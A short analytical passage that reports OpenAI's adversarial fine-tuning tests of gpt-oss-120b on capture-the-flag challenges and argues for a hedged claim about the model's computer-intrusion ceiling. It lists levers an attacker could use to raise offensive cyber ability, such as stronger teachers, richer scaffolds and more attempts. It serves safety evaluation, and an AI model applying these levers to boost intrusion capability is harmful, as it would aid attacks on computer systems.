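It would go too far to say that gpt-oss-120b "cannot exceed o3 in computer intrusion", because neither the training data nor the methods covered everything that a seven-figure attacker could try. A defensible version of the cyber claim would read as follows:

In tests published in August 2025, OpenAI used its own RL software to train a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b on 264 CTF challenges. Given a terminal, a restricted browser and 12 attempts per challenge, the model improved on professional-level challenges by less than the test could reliably detect and still scored slightly below o3. OpenAI also tried SFT on successful runs of one teacher, a precursor of o3, and choosing among several actions at each step. These methods added at most four percentage points. The model solved none of five simulated networks without hints. These results make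 a large, easy gain unlikely for an attacker with similar exercises, teachers, tools and numbers of attempts. They do not set an upper limit for an attacker with better demonstrations, a stronger teacher, a more elaborate scaffold, continued pretraining or hundreds of attempts, even within a seven-figure budget.
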